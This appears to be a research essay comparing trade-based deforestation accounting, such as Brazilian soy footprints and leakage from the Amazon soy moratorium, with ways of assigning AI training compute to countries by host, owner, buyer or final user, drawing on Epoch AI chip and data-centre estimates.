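Multiplying the review's figures gives a rough estimate that 9–23% of tropical deforestation is linked to products bought abroad. This assumes that 45–65% of the clearing becomes farmland and 20–35% of that serves foreign demand.

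Importers may still influence the remaining clearing. A speculator who clears land hoping to sell it to a soy farmer is betting partly on foreign demand, even if no soy ever grows there. The reviewers accept that rules on international supply chains could discourage speculative clearing. But a trade account cannot attribute those hectares to an importer, because there is no shipment to link them to.

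An account that assigned compute to final users would have a similar gap for training runs that never led to a released model, but it would include those runs if it assigned compute to the developer who paid for them.

### Dividing up harm and predicting change

Every share so far comes from attributional accounting, which divides harm that has already happened among the parties by a rule, so the shares add up to 100% of the harm the accountant chose to divide. Consequential analysis predicts how the total harm would change if someone acted differently, for example if a buyer stopped buying. Those predicted changes need not add up to 100%, because several parties may each have been able to prevent the same clearing.

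The two methods can give very different answers. In the invented country from the previous section, farmers harvest 2.4 million tonnes of soy a year, and the account assigns 0.001 ha of deforestation to each tonne. If a new foreign buyer wants 3,000 tonnes a year and a hectare yields three tonnes, farmers need another 1,000 ha.

If farmers clear 1,000 ha of forest to supply the new buyer, that buyer has caused 1,000 ha of deforestation. But the account spreads this clearing over five years and the whole national harvest. It assigns the new buyer about 3 ha a year, or 16 ha over the five years, and nearly all the rest to buyers whose purchases did not change. If the farmers use old pasture instead, and nobody clears forest to replace that pasture, the new buyer has caused no deforestation, but the account still assigns it about 3 ha a year.

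Stopping is not simply the reverse of starting. The forest does not return when a buyer leaves, and the price of soy falls, which encourages other buyers to take more. In the simplest market model, for a small change,

fall in production = purchases withdrawn × s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which farmers cut production when the price falls by 1%, and d is the percentage by which other buyers increase their purchases. If s and d are equal, production falls by half of the amount the buyer stopped buying. If other buyers respond three times as strongly as farmers, it falls by a quarter of that amount. How much forest this saves depends on whether farmers would have grown the lost tonnes on newly cleared land.

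*EU's deforestation footprint highlights need for EUDR*, by Trase, estimates that the European Union's imports exposed it to 112,500 ha of deforestation a year in 2021–2023. That much forest would not necessarily have survived if Europeans had stopped buying. Sharma, an economist who has modelled the effect of the EU's rules on soy, notes that the EU is a relatively small buyer and that its restrictions may simply redirect trade.

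With rented chips, s is close to zero when data centres cannot expand quickly, so a cancelled booking mostly goes to another customer.

### What happens when foreign demand rises

Researchers who want to measure how import demand affects deforestation cannot simply compare exports with forest loss, because something else can increase both. In Brazil, for example, genetically engineered soy seeds first sold in 2003 raised yields and allowed farmers to plant in warmer regions, according to IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth in developing countries. China was becoming a major buyer in the same period, and Brazil's annual soybean exports to China grew by $17.4 billion between 2006 and 2017. Nobody could tell from these facts alone how much of the new farmland was due to the seeds and how much to Chinese demand.

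Sharma and Villoria (2026), in *Exports and Deforestation*, tried to isolate the effect of demand. They used data on 138 countries and 18 groups of commodities for 2001–2022, with DeDuCE as the source for deforestation. Their method relies on an instrument, a variable that changes exports but should have no other connection to forest clearing. The instrument is foreign demand. An earlier version of the study, Sharma (2025), in *Foreign Demand, Export Sales, and Deforestation*, explains how it works:

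1. A gravity model, which is a statistical model of trade between pairs of countries, separates each importing country's demand for a product from the exporters' ability to supply it.
2. For each exporting country and commodity, Sharma averages these demands, giving more weight to the destinations that buy more of its exports. China's appetite for soy therefore counts heavily for a country that sells most of its soy to China.
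3. The previous year's average predicts this year's exports. Sharma then estimates how deforestation changes with exports, controlling for the part of exports that foreign demand does not explain.

The model also controls for anything that affects all of a country's commodities in a given year, such as weaker policing of forests, and anything that affects one commodity everywhere, such as a rise in its world price.

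Sharma and Villoria found that a 10% increase in exports raises deforestation for the exported commodities by 2.96%. This is close to the 2.6% increase expected if exports account for 26% of deforestation and each extra tonne adds as much deforestation as the average tonne.

The agreement is mostly a coincidence. The 26% is a proportion of hectares and shows who received the goods, whereas the 2.96% is a response to a change, which depends on whether farmers meet new orders by clearing forest or in other ways. The 2.96% also measures exports by value, not weight. The two numbers can differ widely for individual products, as a comparison of the 2019 shares with Sharma's 2025 estimates shows.

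| Product | Share of its deforestation exported, 2005–2013 | Rise in deforestation if 10% more exports carried the average amount | Estimated rise from 10% more exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 63–77% | 6.3–7.7% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Soybeans | 63–77% | 6.3–7.7% | 3.7–5.0% |
| Cattle | 11% | 1.1% | 3.0–4.4% |

Pendrill and colleagues give a range of 63–77% for a group of crops that includes palm oil and soybeans. Foreigners eat little of the beef, yet extra beef exports seem to cause about three or four times as much clearing as their share of the beef would suggest. Perhaps ranchers fill new export orders from the forest frontier and supply the domestic market from older pastures. Sharma found almost no effect for maize and rice, possibly because farmers can grow more of them on land that is already clear.

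The estimates in the 2025 version do not control for permanent differences between commodities within a country, such as Brazil's natural advantages in growing soy. Sharma argues that doing so would hide part of the effect, because these advantages are one way foreign demand leads to clearing. But without that control, the comparison may partly reflect which crops do well near forests.

Where DeDuCE lacks a crop map, it bases its deforestation data on crop expansion. An export boom that makes farmers plant more soy on old farmland can therefore increase the deforestation assigned to soy, even if soy farmers cleared nothing. The more cautious of Sharma's two overall estimates was a 2.4% increase in deforestation for a 10% rise in exports, and its confidence interval included zero.

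In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Sharma and Villoria also attribute about 53 million ha of clearing between 2001 and 2022, or 49% of the forest that became farmland, to increases in international demand. This can exceed the traded share because exports of many crops grew several times over, and because the calculation estimates how much clearing would not have happened without the growth in demand, regardless of who ate the crops.

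Still, the 49% figure is less reliable than the 2.96% estimate of the response to exports. The November 2025 version gave 25–37% instead of 49%, although its estimates of the response, 2.4% and 3.8%, were on either side of 2.96%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the extrapolation.

A larger response in exporting countries does not necessarily mean less forest worldwide. *Deforestation*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models world trade where countries can specialise and workers can leave farming. In that model, eliminating all agricultural tariffs has a limited effect on global deforestation. According to Sharma's summary of the research, countries with a strong advantage in agriculture, such as Brazil, tend to lose forest while others regain it. Trade can therefore cause clearing in one country and prevent it in another, but an account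 of Brazil's exports would record only the clearing.

### Where importers matter most

The global average understates importers' role in some places. Pendrill and colleagues found that Paraguay exported 65% of its embodied deforestation and Indonesia 48%. For crops alone, the worldwide share was 40%, twice the share of cropland used for exports. A few countries with heavy deforestation account for most of that difference. Indonesia, Brazil and Argentina together had 44% of the deforestation for crops and exported between 49% and 76% of it.

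Countries whose forests were stable or growing consumed 79% of the deforestation embodied in trade. For these countries as a group, imported deforestation was equivalent to a third of their net gain in forest, or a quarter after subtracting the deforestation in their own exports. In 16 of them, imported deforestation exceeded the gain. Britain's forests grew by 17,000 ha a year between 2010 and 2013, while its imports were linked to 31,000 ha of deforestation a year. Even if the area gained at home equalled the area cleared abroad, the overall effect would probably be harmful, because clearing tropical forest typically does more damage to wildlife and carbon stores than regrowth in cooler countries repairs.

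This is a strong reply to anyone who regards deforestation as purely the producers' problem, because a territorial account would show Britain's forests growing and omit the loss abroad. But it does not follow that Britain's forests grew because it imported food. Pendrill and colleagues write that their analysis "does not say anything about causality" in this sense. A government short of forest might protect what remains and import more food as a result. Or economic growth might draw people away from farms, so that forests return, while higher incomes lead the same people to eat more imported beef and chocolate.

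There is some evidence of displacement in individual countries. West and colleagues describe a study of Vietnam, which began to regain forest in 1992 partly by obtaining wood from abroad. The resulting deforestation elsewhere was equivalent to 39% of Vietnam's regrowth.

Foreign demand therefore increases forest clearing for certain products, most clearly palm oil, rubber and cocoa, and matters most in a limited number of exporting countries, but the general claim that importing consumers drive deforestation is too broad. Foreign demand accounts for a minority of the deforestation that researchers can link to products, though its causal effect may be larger or smaller than that share. A trade account can help an importer find the products and places where its purchases are most likely to matter. Showing that the importer caused the deforestation in its account would also require evidence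 of what farmers and other buyers would have done without it. The same kind of evidence would be needed to show that a developer caused all the computing it paid for.

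## Who the buyer of training compute is, and what the records show

An accountant has to work out which computing was a developer's before asking what the developer caused. For soy, the importer is listed on a customs form. But a training run can involve a developer in one country, chips in another, a chip owner from a third and users all over the world, and an accountant could reasonably assign the run to any of them.

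### Four accounts of one run

A firm from country A commissions and pays for a hypothetical training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips are in country B and belong to a company from country C. Of the finished model's use, 20% takes place in A, 50% in D and 30% in E.

| Account | Rule | Result (FLOP) | Nearest counterpart for soy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The country where the chips run | B: 2 × 10²⁶ | Brazil, where farmers cleared the forest |
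| Owner | The home state of the company that owns the chips | C: 2 × 10²⁶ | The home state of whoever owns the farm |
| Buyer | The home state of the developer that commissions and pays for the run | A: 2 × 10²⁶ | The home state of the mill that orders soy to make feed |
| Final user | The countries where people use the model, in proportion to use | A: 4 × 10²⁵, D: 1 × 10²⁶, E: 6 × 10²⁵ | Germany, where people buy the leather |

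All four accounts describe the same events and add up to the same total, so no further fact about the training run would prove any of them wrong. Which one to use depends on what it is for.

The buyer account is close to the direct-trade boundary that Trase applied to Germany. The firm in A imports a computing service from B, so the training run is assigned to A. But the firm then sells access to people in D and E, and adjusting for re-exports would leave A with only the 20% that people use at home. A resembles the Netherlands, which re-exports goods that arrive at Rotterdam.

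Unlike a port, which does not choose what is in the containers, the developer decides how large the run will be, which data to use and whether to release the result. A mill that turns soy into feed is a better comparison, but a mill usually has some idea of next month's orders. A developer pays for the whole run before it has a product to sell, and many of the model's eventual users will not have heard of it when training ends. In this respect the developer resembles an investor, which statisticians already have rules for treating.

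### Training as capital formation

National accounts, the statistics behind figures such as gross domestic product, separate what a business uses up from what it keeps. A baker's flour is an intermediate input because it is used up in making the bread, while the oven is an asset, and buying it counts as capital formation. A trained model is more like the oven, since the developer pays for it once and then uses it to produce answers for as long as customers want them.

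The rules do not yet name AI models as a type of asset. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that AI investment has no standard definition as a separate category. It relates this investment to computer equipment, software, databases, and research and development, which already count as assets. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, adds data to the list. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes AI as fundamentally software that firms develop for use in production and often provide to customers.

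A developer that builds a model for its own use pays no market price for it, so statisticians value the model by adding up what the firm spent to build it. The UN Statistics Division expects the 2025 rules to make the use of this method more consistent. The costs would include rent for the chips in B. The model would then appear in A's accounts as an asset with a dollar value, without a FLOP figure.

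Whether the training run stays with the buyer depends on how an environmental account treats assets. In the input-output formula behind Trase's full-consumption figure, a country's final purchases normally include new machines and buildings as well as consumer goods and services. If a factory in A installs a steel press, the emissions from making the press are assigned to A, even if the factory exports everything it produces. By the same rule, the training run would be assigned to A. An accountant who followed the usual convention would therefore trace the run no further than the buyer, which is probably the best support carbon accounting gives the buyer account.

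Some researchers who use these models consider the convention a flaw. Södersten and Lenzen, in *A supply-use approach to capital endogenisation*, point out that businesses use capital goods to produce other goods and services, so a footprint that leaves out capital omits part of what those goods and services required. *Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models* (Södersten, Wood and Hertwich, 2018) attributes nearly 30% of global greenhouse gas emissions to the production of capital goods. Environmental Footprints' *The carbon footprint of capital* notes that product footprints usually exclude the machinery, roads, ports and warehouses behind a product, and calls the resulting error too large to ignore.

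The remedy is to treat capital as an input to whatever it later helps to produce. For a training run, that means

training compute assigned to a country = total training compute × (use in that country ÷ all use over the model's life)

Nobody knows how many messages a model will answer in its lifetime until the developer retires it. An accountant who wants figures sooner has to amortise the training run over an assumed life, as Pendrill and colleagues did with forest clearings. For example, a hypothetical run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP amortised over two years contributes 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Suppose users send nine billion messages in the first year and then, because a better model has come out, one billion in the second. Each message in the first year is assigned about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training and each message in the second is assigned 10¹⁷, nine times as much, although the model has not changed.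 Dividing the whole run by lifetime messages gives 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for every message, but only in retrospect.

A strict account would also trace use beyond the developer's customers to the people those customers serve. If a bank in D uses the model to answer questions from depositors in E, that use would be counted under E. The bank may know where its depositors live, but the developer probably does not.

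### One model serves everyone at once

Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The invented model used twice that. Under each of the first three accounts, one country is over the threshold (B, C or A, depending on the account). Under the final-user account, no country is, because even D, with half of all the use, is assigned exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. But a person in E who opens the chatbot is using a model trained with the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although this account assigns E only 30% of that compute.

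Soy is what economists call a rival good, because a tonne that cattle eat in country D is no longer available to country E. A country that takes 30% of the harvest therefore has 30% of the soy. A trained model, by contrast, is non-rival, because one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. Copying it costs next to nothing and requires no further training.

Consumption-based accounts depend on subtracting exports, which is harder to justify for AI models than for soy. Brazil has less soy after exporting it, but if a firm in country A sells 80% of its model's services abroad, A still has the entire model. The subtraction nevertheless takes 80% of the training compute out of A's account.

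A country's share can also change when its own use does not. If everyone in E stops using the model, the training compute remains 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the account has to divide it between A and D. A's share rises from 4 × 10²⁵ to about 5.7 × 10²⁵ and D's from 10²⁶ to about 1.4 × 10²⁶, which puts D over the threshold because people in E stopped using the model. Soy accounts have a smaller version of this problem, since they spread past clearing over the current harvest, but lower demand for soy can at least lead to less clearing later, while lower demand for a finished model cannot undo its training.

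The more widely a model's use is spread across countries, the less of its training compute is attributed to each one. If people in 200 countries used a model equally, the developer could train it with up to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before any country's share exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

One possible solution is to assign the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to every country with access. A, D and E would then have 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP between them, three times the computing that took place. That might be a sensible way to list the countries exposed to the model, but it would defeat the purpose of the account, which was to have shares that add up to the total.

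Final-user shares would still suit some purposes. The carbon dioxide from generating the run's electricity can be divided among users as reasonably as the emissions from a steel press. Inference, which means running the finished model, also divides fairly well, because each question takes up chip time that no other question can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A consumption account could therefore handle roughly half of OpenAI's compute much as it handles soy. It doesn't work for the other half when what matters is what the resulting model can do.

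### Subsidiaries, partners and copies

The buyer account avoids this problem as long as one company commissions one run from scratch. Companies don't always oblige.

Suppose the firm in A sets up a subsidiary in D, and the subsidiary signs the contract for the chips. The training run is assigned to D if the buyer is the company that signed, and to A if the buyer is its ultimate parent. The second rule is harder to get around, but it can also credit a country with activity that takes place almost entirely elsewhere. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the supply chain positions held by a country's companies with those on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, and production and operations on Swiss territory to one. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough by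 itself to establish that a government has control.

A lab inside a large company may not buy its compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of their computing time from their parent companies. The parent is both owner and buyer, and the only evidence of how much the lab received is an internal budget.

Partnerships raise the difficulty with shares again. Suppose the firm in A pays 60% of the cost of the run and a partner from country F pays 40%. Dividing the compute by cost gives A 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and F 8 × 10²⁵. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* instead splits the compute of models associated with several countries equally, which would give A and F 10²⁶ each. Neither partner would then be over the threshold, though both may have a complete copy of the model.

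When developers build on one another's models, it is usually clear who bought each run, but less clear how much earlier computing came with it. Suppose the firm in A publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. A company in D then spends 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). As the buyer of that run, D is assigned 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half a percent of what went into the original and a very poor indication of the model the company now has. Counting the original as well gives D 2.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if fifty companies do the same, this method attributes about 10²⁸ FLOP to them in total, forty times the computing actually done.

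Trade accountants faced a similar double-counting problem with processed food, and solved it by converting products back into the crops they were made from, so that each hectare counted only once. This works because each bean goes to only one factory, but any number of users can hold copies of the same open weights. A developer that publishes weights generally doesn't know who runs the model, so final use goes unrecorded too.

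A developer can also train a new model on an older one's answers. Suppose a firm in E pays the firm in A for answers that make up 1% of the older model's lifetime use. A strict account treats this as an intermediate purchase and passes on 1% of the original training compute, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the answers. That share may greatly understate or overstate how much ability the new model gained. If the firm in E instead collects answers that other people have posted online, there is no purchase to trace.

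### Following the chips

An accountant needs records even in the simple case of one buyer and one training run. Chips pass through customs and so appear in trade statistics, but these are not a very good source. Most international trade data use six-digit product codes, which mix AI hardware with other goods, according to the US Federal Reserve (2026). Including the code for laptops, for example, may overstate trade in AI products. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to high-end servers, and many of these goods have other uses.

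In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to sort the ten-digit product codes in American import records and found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. But the category covers whatever goes into building and operating AI infrastructure, so it measures the construction boom better than it measures training.

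Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a narrower attempt that counts only AI chips. Its database, updated in November 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. It indicates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is the closest thing to a host-state account of chips, but it has the same faults as the customs data it uses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Any estimate of the compute to assign to China would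 have to allow for that range.

The cloud companies know where their own chips are. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers in October 2023 and listed 187 cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that customers can choose between. Of these, 101 offered the graphics chips that AI uses, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The count doesn't show how many chips each region held, and none of the ten experts they interviewed, three of them from cloud companies, would or could say. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the world's graphics-chip clusters, and China 15%.

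Data on where chips are located may improve. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses methods of verifying a chip's location, mainly to catch smugglers. If these methods work, they will improve the host-state account but will not help much with the buyer account, because knowing that a chip is in Malaysia does not show who is renting it.

### Owners and users

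Epoch AI estimates separately who owns AI chips and who uses them. Its ownership estimates start with chip sales. Most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI infers them from other data, such as revenue in Nvidia's case. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

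Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the conventions behind such figures. Compute that a developer rents counts as the cloud company's. A data centre with several investors may be counted as the technology company's alone. The estimates leave out smuggled chips. They also don't cover location, so they can't show, for example, how much of Microsoft's compute is in Sweden.

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of compute use cover five American developers. For each developer, a model samples many combinations of plausible inputs and calculates a result for each combination. The median result is the central estimate, and the middle 90% of results gives the range.

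| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and an estimate of the lab's share |
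| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its known data centres |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones because OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Dividing the power by what each type of chip draws gives the number of chips. Epoch allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips.

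As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by likely rental prices. That gave 1.64 million, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 the two methods agree less well, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, although the ranges overlap.

The figure for Anthropic has a weaker basis. Its main input, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI wrote for its investors. That number would put Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's size, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was about 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may exist because most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its chips were cheaper, or the two companies count differently. Epoch AI widened the range to allow for error. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built largely for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then,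 which gives the total some physical support.

The new figures roughly confirm an earlier estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute. The three developers' medians add up to about 3.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's working total at about 16 million if chips take three months to install and 12 million if they take six, so the three developers' share is 22% or 30%. The article also judged that all five developers together probably used less than half. Their September medians add up to 38% of the working total with a three-month delay and 51% with a six-month delay, so whether they used less than half now depends on the delay assumed.

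An account of compute use also has to define "use". Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for that computing and books the revenue, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI took a 20% share of the revenue and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI does not count that computing as OpenAI's. This choice can change an estimate by 10–25%. These cases involve running models rather than training them, but they show how much a buyer account would depend on the wording of contracts that outsiders rarely see.

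Owner and buyer accounts give quite different results for companies. OpenAI was probably the world's largest user of compute at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of the chips it used. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The two accounts are much closer for countries. The five biggest owners and all five developers in the table are American, so either account assigns most of this compute to the United States. The accounts would differ for developers that rent from foreign companies, such as the Chinese firms using data centres in South-East Asia, but the September release does not yet cover Chinese developers.

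### Data centres outside the United States

The largest study of the gap between host and owner, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), concerns the companies that operate data centres. It uses public information on 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total, to examine how often a foreign government might have a legal claim over a data centre. Under international law, a state can claim authority over data centres on its territory and can also regulate its own companies abroad. An American cloud company in Norway could therefore be subject to claims from both Norway and the United States.

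Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the authors used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

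American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects by number but almost half by value. Governments often present a local data centre as a route to digital sovereignty, but Richardson and colleagues conclude that building one does not guarantee it. They put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, though they seem to have counted Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without those companies the figure is nearer 49%, which hardly changes the argument.

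They combined this result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, American law could reach about 76% of global capacity, through either the building or its operator. The figure could be too low or too high. It counts every project without a known operator as non-American. If American companies accounted for about 75% of the value of those projects, as they do for the rest, the result would be nearly 90%. But information on Chinese data centres is scarce, and including more of them would lower the figure. The 54% also comes from a survey of very large data centres of all kinds. Using the 72% from Epoch AI's chip database instead gives about 85%, though that mixes two datasets with different coverage.

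The sample is also probably slanted toward government-backed schemes over ordinary commercial ones, because the researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". It includes planned projects, and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

The main gap in the study by Richardson and colleagues, for attributing compute to buyers, is that it records who operates, funds, owns and supplies each data centre but not who rents the computing time. If a Chinese developer trains a model at a site in Malaysia run by an American company, the study would class that site as American. The study also distinguishes a legal claim from control, which depends on enforcement, agreements between governments and whether the company cooperates.

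### From capacity to a training run

None of these sources measures training compute. They measure chips, and a fleet of chips can do almost anything. At 40% of its top 8-bit speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle have finished the invented run in

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.74 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 145,000 seconds

or about 40 hours. Real training would be slower, since not every step can use 8-bit arithmetic and the chips are not all in one place. Still, a fleet of this size could do well over a hundred such runs in a year, or none. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of models that it released. Knowing the size of the fleet therefore tells an accountant very little about the size of any one run.

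Bills identify the buyer better than power figures do. In a filing for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. Nvidia could therefore identify a buyer that bought through its customers. Spending data are also becoming more current. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. But a bill in dollars combines training, experiments and inference, and the same dollar buys more computing on cheap chips than on expensive ones.

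Poleg has attempted a buyer account of training compute by country. He adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models by the developer's country, and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The tally includes only models with a numerical estimate, and since early 2025 Epoch AI has had limited data on the training compute of the leading closed models, whose weights are not public. A country's total could therefore fall simply because its biggest developers stopped giving out information. The tally also records only the developer's country, so nobody can use it to compare that country with where the training took place.

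Even less data is available for the final-user account. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions a new record of how people use ChatGPT, based on metadata from 8.3 million messages, but this is a sample from only one product. Filling in the shares for A, D and E would require data on each model's usage by country over its whole life, including usage of the copies that other companies run.

According to *Consumption-based carbon accounting* (2020), researchers began compiling databases of pollution embodied in trade only around 2005. They could draw on trade statistics and input-output tables that governments already kept. There are no equivalent records of training to compile. A usable record would give each run's total FLOP, its dates, the data centres used, the company that paid and that company's ultimate parent. The developer has most of this information. The cloud company knows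 which customer had which chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer did with them.

The first item on that list would be the easiest to get. Ritchie (2026), who also charted countries' imported deforestation, argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures right away. The figures would show how large each run was and who bought it. Assigning the run to a host state would also require the developer or its cloud company to disclose where the chips were.

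## What happens when training, data centres or companies move

A developer that rents its chips can switch to renting them in another country. If a government starts restricting training on its territory, the developer may train elsewhere, and even a perfect record of where the chips were last year will then be a poor guide to where it will train next year.

Climate economists call this leakage, a word they use in two senses. Weak leakage is the harm done in producing a country's imports, whatever the reason for importing them. Strong leakage is activity that moves because of a rule. If a British steelworks closes because labour is cheaper abroad and Britain imports the steel instead, the emissions from making that steel are only weak leakage. If a carbon tax causes the closure, they are also strong leakage.

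People often confuse the two. LSE, the London School of Economics, describes witnesses who seemed to contradict each other in front of a British parliamentary committee, largely because they were using one term for both ideas. Jakob, Steckel and Edenhofer (2013), in *Consumption- vs. Production-Based Emission Policies*, note that some analysts have read the emissions embodied in trade as a sign that climate policy causes leakage. But a trade account measures only weak leakage. To measure strong leakage, researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the rule:

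leakage rate = extra harm elsewhere ÷ harm prevented where the rule applies

### What the soy moratorium displaced

Brazilian soy offers some of the best evidence on strong leakage. In July 2006, trade associations that handled 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land there. The agreement did not cover the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, so soy farmers could have cleared land there instead.

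Comparing two states suggests that some soy farms and cattle ranches did move. Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018) reports a study that found the deforestation rate in Pará, in the Amazon, fell from 7.8% in 2003 to 2.5% in 2015, while the rate in Tocantins, in the Cerrado, rose from 0.36% to 0.8%. The researchers attributed part of the fall in Pará to farms and ranches moving to Tocantins. But the rates alone are weak evidence about the moratorium, because they start three years before it and clearing was already falling in both regions by 2006.

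Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used a stronger design. They compared deforestation at 279,360 forested points before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the nearby Cerrado, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. This let them separate the moratorium's effect from that of a fall in the soy price, which would affect soy land in both regions, and from that of a government crackdown in the Amazon, which would also affect land unsuitable for soy. They found that the moratorium cut annual deforestation on Amazon land suitable for soy by 0.66 percentage points, which saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, plus or minus 9,000.

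Heilmayr and colleagues then checked whether clearing had moved elsewhere. Clearing of soy land in the Cerrado was no greater close to the boundary than farther away. They also found no significant increase in clearing for uses other than soy, and no relative increase in unmonitored parts of the Amazon. This is good evidence against leakage to neighbouring land. But if the moratorium raised the price of soy, farmers everywhere would have had a reason to clear more, and a comparison of near and distant land would miss that. They accept that they cannot rule out distant or indirect leakage.

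*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) simulated this market response for 2011–2016 with an economic model of world trade and land use. In the model, the moratorium prevented 409,000 ha of clearing where it applied, but more than half of that clearing happened elsewhere instead. The paper also simulated wider rules that were not in force.

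| Rule in the simulation | Share of Brazil's forest covered | Leakage within Brazil | Leakage abroad | Net forest saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy moratorium | 10% | 53% | 3% | 180,000 ha |
| Moratorium plus companies' other pledges | 13% | 47% | 3% | 288,000 ha |
| Rule for every company exporting to the EU | 15% | 43% | About 3% | 398,000 ha |

Little clearing moved abroad because American farmers, who compete with Brazilians for Chinese customers, made up most of the shortfall in soy on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues warn that this may not apply to palm oil, since oil palms mostly grow where rainforest does. So leakage depends on what the new location is like as well as how much production moves there.

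Villoria and colleagues' result for the EU rule depends on the assumption that a company selling to Europe would stop buying soy from cleared land altogether. If the company instead sent its clean soy to Europe and the rest to China, the rule would divert trade and save much less forest. Europe's bargaining position has also weakened, as its share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% in 2011 to 9% in 2017.

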